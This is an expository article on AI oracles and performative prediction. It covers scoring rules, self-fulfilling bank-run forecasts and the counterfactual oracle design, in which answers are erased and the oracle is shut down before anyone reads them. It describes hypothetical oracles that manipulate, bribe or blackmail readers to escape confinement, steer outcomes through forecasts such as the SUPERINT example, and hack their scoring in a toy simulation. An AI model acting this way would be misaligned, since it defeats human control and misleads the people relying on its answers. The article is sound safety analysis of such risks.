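# Counterfactual Oracles and the Problem of Predicting How People React to an Oracle's Own Answers

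## How an answer can change what it predicts

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that can affect the world only through its answers to questions. If it estimates how likely a bank is to fail, people act on the estimate, and what they do can change whether the bank fails. A counterfactual oracle is one proposed remedy. Its designers reward it only on the rare occasions when a random event hides its answer from everybody, so it does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read the answer. Other proposals are to find an answer that stays correct after people have read it, to train a predictor that has no incentive to influence events through its answers, or to restrict what the system may answer.

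### Why build a system that only answers questions

The proposal starts from the worry that an AI system with its own goals may pursue them in ways its owners dislike, and that a very capable system would be hard to stop. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes the oracle as a way to get some use out of such a system at lower risk. Engineers confine the system (usually called "boxing"), leave it a single output channel, and ask it questions. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives a more recent form of the same hope, that a system that only reports what it believes will never develop the drive to reshape the world that makes goal-directed agents dangerous.

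Confinement can keep an oracle from using networks or robot arms, but it can't block the answers, since they are what the owners wanted the system for. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume perfect confinement for the sake of argument and point out that a sufficiently knowledgeable oracle might still trick, bribe or blackmail the people who read its answers, or give answers whose side effects eventually lead to its release. Nobody knows how easy this would be, so they assume the worst, that at least one of the outputs open to the oracle would free it.

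The problem arises even if an oracle has no goal of deceiving anyone or escaping, because it still gives its forecast to a reader, meaning any person or institution that sees the answer and may act on it. Heitzig points out that people consult an oracle because they want the answer to inform and move them. Nobody can close this last channel without giving up most of the system's value, so the designer has to decide what number the oracle should report, given that somebody will read it.

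### Scoring a forecast that has no effect

To train an oracle, its designers need some way of grading its answers, and the natural one is to wait and compare each answer with what happened. A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring forecasts under which stating one's true belief is best, provided the forecast does not affect the event. Squared error is the familiar case. If the oracle reports a probability p, it pays a penalty of (1 − p)² when the event happens and p² when it does not. An oracle that believes the true probability to be q therefore expects to pay

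q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term on the right does not contain p, so the oracle's report cannot change it. The first term is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the oracle minimizes its expected penalty by reporting q. If q is 21%, for example, the expected penalty is 0.166 for reporting 21%, 0.178 for reporting 10%, and 0.174 for reporting 30%.

Squared error belongs to a large family of scoring rules. Let F be the quantity being forecast (a share price, say, or an event coded as 1 or 0) and o the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke pick any strictly convex, differentiable function h and award the score h(o) + (F − o)h′(o). This is the height, at F, of the tangent to h at o, so the forecaster's expected score is the height of that tangent at the mean of F. A tangent to a strictly convex curve lies below the curve everywhere except where it touches, so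 the forecaster does best by reporting the mean, which makes the tangent touch the curve there. With h(o) = o², the score is F² minus the squared error, and the forecaster cannot influence F².

The proof that honesty is the best strategy depends on the "cannot influence" condition, because it treats q as a fixed fact about the world. If people read p and respond, q depends on p. Changing the forecast then changes both terms in the formula above, and the proof fails.

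### A bank and its depositors

Suppose a bank will fail within the year with probability 21% if nobody publishes a forecast. This is the unread baseline, the probability the event has if nobody sees any answer. Depositors who do read a forecast take out some of their money, and the worse the forecast, the more they take out. Their withdrawals raise the risk to

g(p) = 0.21 + 0.3p.

The function g is the reaction function: for each answer p, it gives the probability the event has once people have read p.

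| Forecast that depositors read | Risk of failure afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0% | 21.0% |
| 21% | 27.3% |
| 27.3% | 29.2% |
| 30% | 30.0% |
| 50% | 36.0% |
| 100% | 51.0% |

A forecast of 21% is correct until it is published, which raises the risk to 27.3%. Correcting the forecast to 27.3% does not help, because depositors read the correction too. Forecasts below 30% turn out too low, and those above 30% too high. Only a forecast of 30%, the solution to p = 0.21 + 0.3p, is still correct after people have read it. An answer for which g(p) = p is a self-consistent answer, or a fixed point of the reaction function.

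*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) contains a model of much the same reaction, called "drift", in which the probability after a forecast is a weighted mix of the forecast and an underlying probability. The bank example has this form, with a weight of 0.3 on the forecast and an underlying probability of 30%. The interpretation differs slightly, because in the drift model a forecast equal to the underlying probability leaves it unchanged, whereas in the bank example a forecast of 30% is true only because publishing it raises the risk from 21%. Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated a stronger reaction, in which a fictional company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the profit the oracle predicted. A company on course for a profit of 6 that received a forecast of 6 ended up with 7.8. By the same algebra as before, its self-consistent forecast would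 have been 10.5.

### The debate over public predictions

People were asking whether anyone can publicly predict social events long before AI. The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, took up the question in his 1928 thesis. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that many of his contemporaries hoped to predict the economy with the new statistics, which Morgenstern thought was futile. He argued that any economic forecast published with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome it predicted. He thought this problem was inherent to social prediction and absent from forecasts of natural events. One of his illustrations was Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Professor Moriarty by train. If Holmes plans to ride to Dover, Moriarty will wait for him there, so Holmes should get off at an intermediate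 station. But Moriarty can work this out too, which gives Holmes a reason to ride on to Dover, and so on without end.

The standard example comes from Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). Its fictional Last National Bank is solvent in 1932 until a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money, which ruins the bank. Merton argued that public predictions become part of the situation they describe. Forecasts of the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect its orbit. He defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as a false definition of a situation that prompts behaviour which makes it true, and he mentioned its opposite, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote. Traffic forecasts are a present-day example of this opposite, since a service that predicts an empty road can draw enough drivers to fill it, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note.

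Merton also saw that such a prophecy produces misleading evidence about itself, since the prophet can point to the ruined bank as proof of having been right. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, makes this mistake part of the definition. On his account, a belief about the bank leads to withdrawals and then to failure, while the people involved think the belief reflected a weakness that was there from the start. To tell whether the belief caused the failure or reflected an existing weakness, one has to ask what would have happened if people had believed something else. A procedure that only records forecasts and outcomes cannot do this, because in both cases it records a forecast of failure followed by a failure. Designers would ordinarily grade an oracle on this kind of record.

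The most fitting name for this subject is Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect". In *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957, he used it for the influence of a prediction on the predicted event, because in the Greek story the oracle's prophecy helps to set off the events that fulfil it. Popper thought the effect bore on whether the human sciences can share the methods of the natural sciences. *Popper and the Oedipus effect*, a later philosophical paper, argues that he never resolved the inconsistencies the effect created in his position.

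By then three economists had offered a formal reply to the pessimists. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied the price of a commodity whose suppliers respond to a published price forecast. Herbert Simon, in a paper of the same year, studied election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the predicted winner (a bandwagon effect) or the predicted loser (an underdog effect). Simon got the problem from Friedrich Hayek, according to Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. Grunberg and Modigliani separated private predictions, which change nothing because nobody else sees them, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction can come true despite its own effects.

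Their answer rests on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. In the form needed here, the theorem guarantees that a continuous function from a closed, bounded region without holes or dents into itself maps at least one point to itself. When the forecast is a single probability, the region is the interval from 0 to 1, and school calculus is enough to prove the result. Let g(p) be the probability of the event after the oracle announces p. The gap g(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, because g(p) is itself between 0 and 1. If g is continuous, the gap must therefore be zero for some p from 0 to 1, and an oracle that announces that p is correct.

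Simon's version uses a square with the forecast along the bottom, the resulting probability up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge that stays inside the square must touch the diagonal. The line for the bank starts at 21%, ends at 51%, and crosses the diagonal at 30%.

The argument applies equally to forecasts that undermine themselves. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* includes a second model, "reversion", in which a confident forecast pulls the probability back towards 50%, as when supporters stay at home because they think their candidate is sure to win. If a candidate has an underlying chance of 80% in this model, publishing a forecast of 80% cuts her chance to about 69%, but publishing a forecast of about 73% makes her chance match the forecast.

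Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of predicting social events are those of private prediction, and that publishing a prediction does not make a correct one impossible if it was possible in private. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster has to know the reaction function. In Grunberg and Modigliani's model, that means knowing every equation, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast. A correct public forecast may therefore exist without anyone ever finding it. Perdomo likewise notes that the 1954 papers proved that a correct forecast exists but did not address how to find it. They also did not show that there is only one, and a curve steeper than the bank's may cross the diagonal several times.

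Economists nonetheless built on the result. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), it contributed to John Muth's 1961 theory of rational expectations, although Modigliani and Simon both had a low opinion of that theory. Later work made the claim more modest. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modelled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the prediction draws on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, claimed that at least one correct prediction exists in "most cases" of self-defeating forecasts.

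### A reader who does the opposite

A case outside that "most" is easy to construct. Suppose an oracle publishes the probability p that Holmes will ride to Dover, and Holmes reads it. He gets off early if p is above 50% and rides to Dover if p is below 50%. At exactly 50% he has nothing to contradict, so say he rides to Dover out of habit. Then g(p) is 1 for every forecast up to and including 50% and 0 for every forecast above it, so no forecast is self-consistent. In Simon's square, the graph of g runs along the top edge to the middle, then jumps to the bottom edge.

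The theorem doesn't apply here because Holmes's response to the forecast jumps. If his chance of riding on fell steadily from 1 to 0 as the forecast rose from 49% to 51%, the line would cross the diagonal at 50%, and a forecast of 50% would be true. It would also be useless to Moriarty, who would have guessed 50% without an oracle. Continuity guarantees that a correct answer exists, but not that it is informative.

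*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* reports Richard Henshel's 1995 criticism that continuous reaction functions, which have no jumps, misrepresent social life and that the theorem therefore rarely applies. This seems too strong for large crowds. Votes come in whole numbers, so Simon's curve moves in steps, but with a million small steps some forecast will still be very close to the truth. Contrarian behaviour may even help the theorem apply. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers avoiding a jam might, from "trackers", who do the same as others, as in a bank run. In his model, the 1954 conclusion holds only where hermits make up a significant share of the group.

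The objection has more force when one powerful reader follows a rule. Suppose a regulator rescues the bank whenever the published forecast exceeds 25%, and a rescue cuts the risk of failure to 5%. A forecast p of up to 25% still leads to a risk of 0.21 + 0.3p, which is always higher than p. A forecast above 25% leads to a risk of 5%. The fixed point at 30% is gone, and no other forecast matches the risk it produces, even though no one is acting perversely.

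A forecaster who is allowed to randomise can partly avoid this problem. Suppose the oracle tosses a coin and tells Holmes either 49% or 51%. He then rides to Dover half the time, which matches the average forecast of 50%. Perdomo proves more generally that a learning procedure can efficiently find randomised forecasts that pass a wide range of statistical tests, including this comparison of averages, however abruptly outcomes respond to forecasts. The same paper shows that forecasts can pass such tests and still explain none of the variation in outcomes, as in Moriarty's case.

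In the original bank example, without the regulator, two answers are defensible. A forecast of 21% is correct about a world in which nobody sees it, and it measures the state of the bank without the depositors' response to the oracle. Heitzig objects that once someone has read the answer, the assumption that nobody reads it is false. A forecast of 30% is correct about the world the depositors are actually in, though partly because the oracle announced it. An oracle's designer has to choose whether its answer should describe the world in which people read it or the one in which they do not.

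## What an oracle says when it is scored on what actually happens

Suppose a designer leaves that choice to the scoring and penalizes the oracle by the squared error of each published forecast. If the oracle knows the reaction function exactly and reports the number that minimizes its expected penalty, its forecast for the bank describes neither world.

### The best-scoring forecast for the bank

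With g(p) in place of a fixed probability, the expected penalty is

g(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − g(p))p² = (p − g(p))² + g(p)(1 − g(p)).

The first term on the right is the squared gap between the forecast and the risk that follows it. The second is the variance of the outcome, which is largest when the chance of failure is 50% and zero when failure is certain or impossible. Both terms now depend on the forecast, so the oracle can lower its penalty by matching the risk or by making the outcome easier to predict.

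Substituting g(p) = 0.21 + 0.3p and multiplying out gives 0.4p² − 0.12p + 0.21, which is lowest at p = 0.12/0.8 = 15%.

| Forecast | Risk of failure afterwards | Squared miss | Variance | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.0% | 0.044 | 0.166 | 0.210 |
| 15% | 25.5% | 0.011 | 0.190 | 0.201 |
| 21% | 27.3% | 0.004 | 0.198 | 0.202 |
| 30% | 30.0% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 50% | 36.0% | 0.020 | 0.230 | 0.250 |

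The oracle therefore announces 15%, even though it correctly predicts that the bank will then fail 25.5% of the time. This answer is neither the chance of failure if no one reads the forecast nor the self-consistent forecast of 30%. A forecast of 0%, which is wrong by 21 points, receives the same expected penalty as the truthful 30%.

The reason is that a forecast gives the oracle a stake in the outcome. An oracle that says 30% pays 0.49 if the bank fails and 0.09 if it survives, so it is 0.40 better off if the bank survives, and a lower forecast helps the bank survive by keeping some depositors calm. Moving from 30% to 29% adds only 0.00005 to the penalty for missing, because a small miss squared is tiny, and it takes 0.0012 off the variance. The oracle does best to go on lowering the forecast until the two effects balance, which happens where

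p − g(p) = g′(p)(p − ½).

Here g′(p) is the slope of the reaction function, or how many points the risk moves for each point the forecast moves. For the bank, the right-hand side is 0.3 × (−0.35) = −0.105, so the forecast understates the risk by 10.5 points. Between 0% and 100%, the best-scoring forecast is true only if readers do not react to small changes in it or if it is exactly 50%. At 50%, the oracle's penalty is 0.25 whatever happens, so it gains nothing by influencing the outcome.

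In this example the false forecast helps the bank. But suppose depositors react twice as strongly, so that g(p) = 0.21 + 0.6p. The self-consistent forecast is then 52.5%, with an expected penalty of 0.249. The best-scoring forecast is 100%, which has an expected penalty of only 0.19 but raises the bank's risk of failure to 81%, compared with 21% if it were left alone. *underspecification of oracle ai*, a post on the Alignment Forum, warns of this incentive more generally. An oracle graded on accuracy gains by making the world more predictable, and its attempts to do so can be very dangerous even if they never lead to a self-fulfilling prophecy.

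### Why a different scoring rule does not solve the problem

Under other scoring rules, the oracle gives different false answers. The logarithmic rule, which developers use to train language models, gives the oracle a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. Under this rule, the best-scoring forecast for the original bank is about 20.5%, and the bank then fails about 27.2% of the time. The forecast is more accurate than under squared error, but it still understates the risk by nearly seven percentage points.

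Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that every strictly proper rule gives a false forecast a better expected score than an honest one for some readers. (A rule is strictly proper if the honest forecast alone gets the best expected score when forecasts don't affect the outcome.) Their proof starts with perfectly credulous readers, whose reactions make the probability of the event equal whatever the oracle forecasts. Every forecast is then honest, but under squared error a forecast of 30% has an expected penalty of 0.21, while a forecast of 1% has one of about 0.01. Now make the readers slightly less credulous, so that the probability moves a tenth of the way from the forecast back towards 30%. Only a forecast of 30% is now honest. A forecast of 1% leads to a probability of 3.9%, but its expected penalty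 is only 0.038, still lower than the 0.21 for 30%. The same construction works for any strictly proper rule, because some honest forecasts get better expected scores than others and these scores change smoothly as credulity falls.

An existence proof of this kind could rest on unusual cases, so the paper also proves a result about how common they are. If a smooth reaction function is drawn at random from a distribution that does not favour any particular value or slope, then with probability 1 no self-consistent forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is also the best-scoring one. A forecast can be both only if the reaction function's slope is zero at that forecast, or if the scoring rule gives the oracle no stake in the outcome there.

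For questions with two outcomes, designers can make the error arbitrarily small if they know a limit on how strongly readers react. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential rule, whose penalties for misreporting grow very steeply as the forecast rises. To keep the bank forecast within one percentage point of the truth, the rule has to penalise a small misreport near 67% about 150 times as much as the same misreport near 50%. The oracle then forecasts a 31.4% chance of failure, and the bank fails 30.4% of the time. The authors show that every rule with such a guarantee has penalties this uneven, which they consider impractical. A system trained on one might be much worse at estimating probabilities in the range where the rule penalises errors only lightly. The exponential rule also gives higher scores for honest forecasts of failure than for honest forecasts of survival, so if the bank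 had several self-consistent forecasts, the oracle would favour the one with the highest probability of failure.

Even this remedy no longer works when a question has three or more possible outcomes, such as whether the bank will survive, merge or fail. Whatever rule the designer chooses, some reaction within the known limit leads to an error of at least a certain size. When the influence is weak, that size is proportional to the influence.

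Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, extend the impossibility result to forecasters who give a separate probability for each circumstance through which their forecast could affect the outcome, such as each policy a government might adopt. The forecast then no longer affects whether these probabilities are right, but it still affects which circumstance occurs, so an ordinary scoring rule can reward the forecaster for steering towards one where the outcome is easy to predict.

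One of their two remedies is to score the oracle on an unbiased estimate of the distance between its forecast and the probability that the forecast brings about, so that it is penalized only for that distance. A simple version for the bank example needs two similar banks that face the same forecast and fail or survive independently. Let y₁ and y₂ be their outcomes, with 1 for failure and 0 for survival. The product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) then equals (p − g(p))² on average, which is zero at 30% and positive everywhere else. However, designers seldom have a second copy of the bank. And if several forecasts are self-consistent, they all score equally well, so the score does not determine which one the oracle announces.

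### How large the errors can be

For squared error and two outcomes, the formula above limits how far the best-scoring forecast can be from the truth. A forecast is never more than 50 points from 50%, so the error is at most half the influence (the steepest slope of the reaction function). With the bank's slope of 0.3, the limit is 15 points, and the actual error is 10.5.

Oesterheld and colleagues simulated straight-line reactions with slopes from 0 to 1. They found that for slopes up to 0.5, the error can reach the limit, depending on where the self-consistent forecast lies. At a slope of 0.5, the limit is 25 points. For steeper slopes the largest error falls again, because the outcome follows the forecast so closely that almost any forecast is nearly correct.

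A nearly accurate forecast is little reassurance if the oracle can choose among very different forecasts that would all be nearly accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that as the slope approaches 1, the best-scoring forecast can lie almost as far as possible from the only self-consistent one. In their example, the self-consistent forecast is 80%, and below that point the risk moves 0.97 points for every point of forecast. Under squared error the oracle scores best by saying 0%, which leads to a risk of 2.4%. Anyone who compared its forecasts with results would judge it very accurate, since it is only 2.4 points off, even though choosing 0% over 80% has made the event very unlikely instead of likely.

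They also tested questions with five outcomes, using 1,000 randomly generated linear reactions, and 948 of the runs finished within the time limit. The error is the straight-line distance between the forecast probabilities and the true ones. It averaged 0.100 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the runs. The oracle's forecast was on average 0.152 away from the self-consistent forecast. Errors tended to be larger when the influence was stronger, but the correlation was weak (0.31), and the location of the self-consistent forecast mattered more.

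These figures are not estimates for real oracles, because the reactions came from a random generator rather than a study of depositors or investors, and the simulated forecaster knew them perfectly. The simulations do show that even a straight-line reaction with a moderate slope can produce large errors.

### When the only true forecast is a bad one

Stuart Armstrong argued in *Predicting perverse donors* (2019) that even if scoring could make the oracle report an accurate, self-consistent forecast, the outcome may still be as bad for readers as the situation permits. In his example, a donor who can give up to £2,000,000 has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000, but first asks it to predict the gift. The donor then tears up the cheque and writes a new one for £1 less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is zero, because the donor can't give less than that, and the charity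 gets nothing. If the donor instead adds £1 to the prediction, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The results are the same whatever the size of the original cheque, and whether the donor shifts the figure by a pound or a penny.

Even if the charity counts any prediction within £1 as correct, the correct predictions are still unrelated to the original cheque, because every amount from zero to the maximum qualifies. Their average matches the original £1,000,000 only by coincidence, since the donor could have started with a cheque for any other sum.

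The example depends on a donor who follows the prediction pound for pound, a reaction with a slope of exactly 1. Suppose the gift were instead a tenth of the original cheque plus nine-tenths of the prediction, less £1. The self-consistent prediction would then be £999,990, and the charity would lose £10. For the bank, with its slope of 0.3, a one-point change in the baseline moves the self-consistent forecast by about 1.4 points. Self-consistent forecasts can therefore be far from the unread baseline when readers follow them almost one for one, or when the reaction function is irregular enough to cross the diagonal at unexpected points, but otherwise they usually stay fairly close to it.

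Armstrong concedes that the donor is implausible. Real donations follow longer deliberation and seldom depend on predictions, and self-fulfilling prophecies, notably in politics, tend to concern events that could easily have gone either way. He is more worried about forecasts that give the reader a new idea. Suppose the owner of a firm that is worth a million and makes a hundred thousand a year in profit asks an AI for next year's profit and is told zero. The owner concludes that the AI has foreseen some disaster, closes the firm, and makes no profit. If the answer is ten million, the owner looks for the one project that could earn that much, puts all the firm's money into it, and may make the forecast come true.

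Armstrong's most extreme case is a forecast of £192,116,518,914.20. Splitting the digits into numbers from 1 to 26 and converting each to a letter gives SUPERINT, a suggestion to build a superintelligence, which then earns exactly that profit. He stresses that the AI need not be malicious to give this answer. A sufficiently good search for forecasts that come true might find it.

In the comments below the post, one reader doubted that a simple predictor would find such answers, because it learns from past sequences, and those contain no examples of this sort of manipulation. Armstrong replied that it might get there gradually. Readers adjust their behaviour a little even to ordinary forecasts, so a system that learns which ordinary forecasts confirm themselves best also learns something about how to influence people, and the exotic cases would only continue what it already does. His reply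 is plausible for a system that keeps learning from its own published forecasts, but less plausible for one trained on old records and then left unchanged.

There is some experimental evidence that people supply the feedback on which this story depends. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports a study in which 201 people repeatedly chose whether to take one box or two, while an AI predicted their choices. The predictions were arbitrary, with one version of the AI always predicting two boxes and another always predicting one. Over time, people who faced the two-box version behaved more as it predicted, so its accuracy rose, while the accuracy of the one-box version stayed about level. Anyone looking only at the scores would have thought the two-box AI was learning. A system that did learn could have found an easy gain in accuracy by predicting two boxes, though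 choosing boxes in a laboratory is very different from closing a company.

### Four designs in a toy world

Armstrong also compared several designs in a small simulation. In each round, an oracle announces a number x between −5 and 5, and the world then produces a number y whose average and spread both depend on x. The penalty is (x − y)², so the expected penalty is again the squared gap between x and the average y, plus the variance of y. Armstrong made y depend on x in an irregular way to expose different failures. The two main self-consistent forecasts are at −2 and 4, and the outcome is far noisier at 4. The noise eventually vanishes as x falls below −2. A tiny region at 2.5 has no gap and no noise, and it represents cheating, such as hacking the scoring system or tricking the person who reads the answer.

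| Forecast | Average outcome | Squared miss | Variance | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −8 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| −3 | −4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −2.5 | −3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| −2 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 (cheating) | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

Apart from cheating, the oracle scores best by answering −2.5. This answer is false, like the answer of 15% in the bank example, but it misses by only a little and leads to an outcome with no noise.

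The "deluded" oracle does not account for any effect of its forecasts. Its first forecast is a random number, and each later one is the average of all the outcomes so far. In 1,000 runs of 10,000 rounds each, it settled at 4 in 69.3% of runs, with an expected penalty of 16. In the rest it fell until the limit on its answers stopped it at −5, where the penalty was 9. It scored better early on than after it had finished learning. It never settled at −2, although −2 is self-consistent and much less noisy, because near −2 the outcome moves two points for each point of forecast. A forecast slightly too low brings an outcome lower still, which pulls the next forecast further down. Near 4 the outcome moves by less than the forecast, so errors shrink.

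An oracle can therefore do a great deal of damage without modeling its own influence. In the bank example, though, the same averaging procedure would drift to the self-consistent answer of 30%, and some training methods reach self-consistent answers more reliably.

Two other designs take the effects of their answers into account. Each tries a fixed set of answers for 1,000 rounds, then repeats whichever has scored best. When the set was the 11 whole numbers from −5 to 5, the oracle chose −2 in about half the runs and −3 in the other half, since both have an expected penalty of 1. When the set was 101 numbers spaced a tenth apart, the oracle found the cheating answer, 2.5, and gave it for the remaining 9,000 rounds. The larger set also contained −2.5, the best legitimate answer, but it made the oracle worse for its owners because it included 2.5.

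The fourth design is the counterfactual oracle. It learns only from the one round in ten in which the world receives a 0 instead of its answer, and it settles at 1, the average outcome in those rounds. It gains nothing by cheating, because its answer has no effect in the rounds it learns from. But its forecast is wrong once published, because publishing a forecast of 1 leads to an average outcome of 2.

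All four results depend on a reaction function that Armstrong drew by hand, so they are not evidence of how often each failure would occur in practice. The simulation is more useful for showing that choosing an answer for accuracy, for self-consistency or for safety can lead to three different answers.

### False answers, harmful truths and the pursuit of influence

These examples involve three separate harms. One is that the answer is false. A depositor who would withdraw her money if the risk were above 20% reads the oracle's forecast of 15% and leaves it in, although the true risk is 25.5%. Oesterheld and colleagues treat honesty as the standard because readers cannot conclude anything from a forecast if nothing limits how far it can be from the truth.

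Another problem is that a true answer can bring about a bad outcome. The honest forecast of 30% causes nine more failures per hundred such banks than silence does. It also causes more failures than the false forecast of 15%, so in this case making the oracle honest would make the banks less safe. Boeken and colleagues note that a forecast can be correct while the outcome is undesirable.

The problem is worse in Oesterheld and colleagues' own bank-run example, where the self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. The expected squared error is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so the oracle has no reason to prefer 10%, the forecast under which the bank will probably be fine. If the oracle can report any number, it scores best by reporting 100%, which makes a run 94.6% likely and lowers the expected error to 0.054.

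The remaining harm occurs when an oracle chooses an answer because of the power it gives the oracle over the reader. Blackmail and the SUPERINT forecast are examples, and such an answer may be true. Heitzig usefully distinguishes between influence, which readers want from an oracle, and choice among answers. Choice is dangerous because several answers would each be true once announced, and a capable system could learn to pick among them to serve a goal of its own.

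Scoring on outcomes does not always reward influence. If nobody reads the forecast, the oracle forecasts 21% and has an expected penalty of 0.166. If depositors react with a slope of 0.3, its lowest possible expected penalty rises to 0.201, because their panic makes the bank harder to predict. With the baseline held at 21%, influence improves the oracle's score only when the slope passes about 0.62. At 0.79, the oracle can announce certain failure, cause it, and receive no penalty. These figures assume that a forecast can frighten depositors but never reassure them. If a low forecast could bring the risk below 21%, even a little influence might improve the score. The figures also cover only a single forecast. An oracle that also optimized for later scores might give an answer that worsens its current score in order to make readers trust it more later.

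## Predicting the world in which nobody reads the answer

If designers score an oracle only on occasions when nobody has seen its answer, the answer cannot have changed the event, so the ordinary proof that honesty scores best applies again. The counterfactual oracle uses this scoring rule. In the bank example, it reports 21%, the correct forecast if nobody reads it, instead of the 15% that scored best when depositors could read the forecast.

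### Origins

The idea began with a thought experiment by the AI safety researcher Benja Fallenstein about a predictor of tennis matches whose forecasts could change what followed from the matches. To remove this influence, Fallenstein imagined a reasoner on the moon that tries to predict the matches but cannot affect them. This reasoner follows causal decision theory, which judges each option only by what it would cause. Since the reasoner's answer causes nothing on Earth, it has no reason to give anything but its best guess, and the real predictor can copy that guess.

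Stuart Armstrong suggested what he thought was a simpler way to get the same result. Each message passes through a randomised "scrubber" that has a tiny chance of erasing it, and the predictor maximises the message's expected correctness on the assumption that it has been erased. The scrubber almost never triggers, so people still receive nearly all the predictions. Unlike the scenario with the reasoner on the moon, erasures really happen, so designers can observe what follows one and train a system on it.

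### The design, step by step

Armstrong and O'Rourke turned the scrubber into a full procedure for asking one question:

1. The operators choose a quantity F, such as whether the bank fails within the year (1 if it does, 0 if not), and name the source from which a machine will later read its value.
2. The oracle gives an answer o without knowing whether anyone will see it.
3. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer. Erasure, written E, has a small probability ε.
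4. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down at once with a reward of zero, and only afterwards read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic scorer stores it, waits until the value of F is known, and pays the oracle a proper score S(F, o). Then the episode ends.

The whole reward fits in one line:

R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if erasure happens and 0 if it does not.

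The shutdown in step 4 deals with the paper's worst-case assumption that at least one possible answer would persuade its readers to set the oracle free. By the time anyone reads such an answer, the oracle has already received all the reward it will ever get for it. In an erased episode, nobody reads the answer. Without the rare erasures, the setup would be just as safe but useless, because every answer would earn the same reward and the oracle would have no reason to prefer an accurate one.

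The oracle's ignorance in step 2 serves the same purpose. If the oracle knew its answer would be read, it would get zero reward whatever it wrote, so it could write anything.

### Why the best answer is the unread baseline

Write 𝔼 for an average over everything the oracle thinks may happen, and a vertical bar for "given that". Unerased episodes pay nothing, so the expected reward comes entirely from the erased ones:

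𝔼(R) = ε · 𝔼(S(F, o) | E).

With the family of scoring rules from earlier, S(F, o) = h(o) + (F − o)h′(o), this becomes

𝔼(R) = ε · [h(o) + (𝔼(F | E, o) − o)h′(o)].

In the earlier calculations, the mean of F moved with the forecast, and that was what broke the proof. Here it can't move. When E happens, nobody has read o, so 𝔼(F | E, o) equals 𝔼(F | E) for every o. The earlier tangent argument therefore holds again, and the oracle does best by answering

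o = 𝔼(F | E),

the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

In the bank example, the expected penalty under squared error is ε times (p − 0.21)² + 0.166, so the oracle minimises it by answering 21%. Answering 15% would add 0.0036 to the expected penalty in each erased episode without calming any depositors, because none of them see the answer.

The factor ε multiplies the whole expression, so an oracle that maximises its reward perfectly gives the same answer whether the probability of erasure is one in two or one in a million. But the draw has to be beyond the oracle's control. The oracle would otherwise try to prevent erasures, because under squared error its reward is negative in erased episodes and zero in all others. The erased answer also has to stay hidden, since any leak makes the mean of F depend on o again.

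### The case for the design

An ordinary oracle is dangerous because its answers can affect the events that determine its reward. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) analyses this with graphs whose arrows stand for causal influence. An agent has an incentive to control some part of the world if doing so could raise its expected reward, which is possible only if a chain of arrows leads from that part of the world to the reward. For an ordinary oracle, arrows run from the answer to the world and from the world to the reward. A counterfactual oracle alternates between two modes, each of which lacks one of these arrows.

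| Situation | Can the answer change events? | Does the reward depend on events? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oracle | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer read | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer erased | No | Yes |

So the oracle never has both the ability and the incentive to influence events at the same time. This argument holds however persuasive the oracle is and however gullible its readers are, which is useful if nobody can measure either. But it assumes that the graph is complete. If the oracle could corrupt the scorer, or cared about its reward in later episodes, the graph would be missing arrows.

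The oracle also never has to model how readers react to it, because the reaction function g does not appear in the derivation. When depositors react twice as strongly, the best-scoring published forecast is 100%, but the counterfactual oracle still forecasts 21%, and the risk rises to 33.6%.

A counterfactual oracle has an answer to give even when no self-consistent answer exists. When the regulator rescues the bank after a bad forecast, no published forecast comes true, but the bank still has a definite chance of failing if there is no forecast. Similarly, Holmes either rides to Dover or gets off early when nobody has announced a probability for him to contradict. Where several self-consistent answers exist, the counterfactual oracle does not have to choose among them, so it avoids the discretion that worries Heitzig. For the perverse donor, it predicts the £1,000,000 on the original cheque.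 The donor then writes a new cheque for £999,999, so the charity loses £1 rather than the whole donation.

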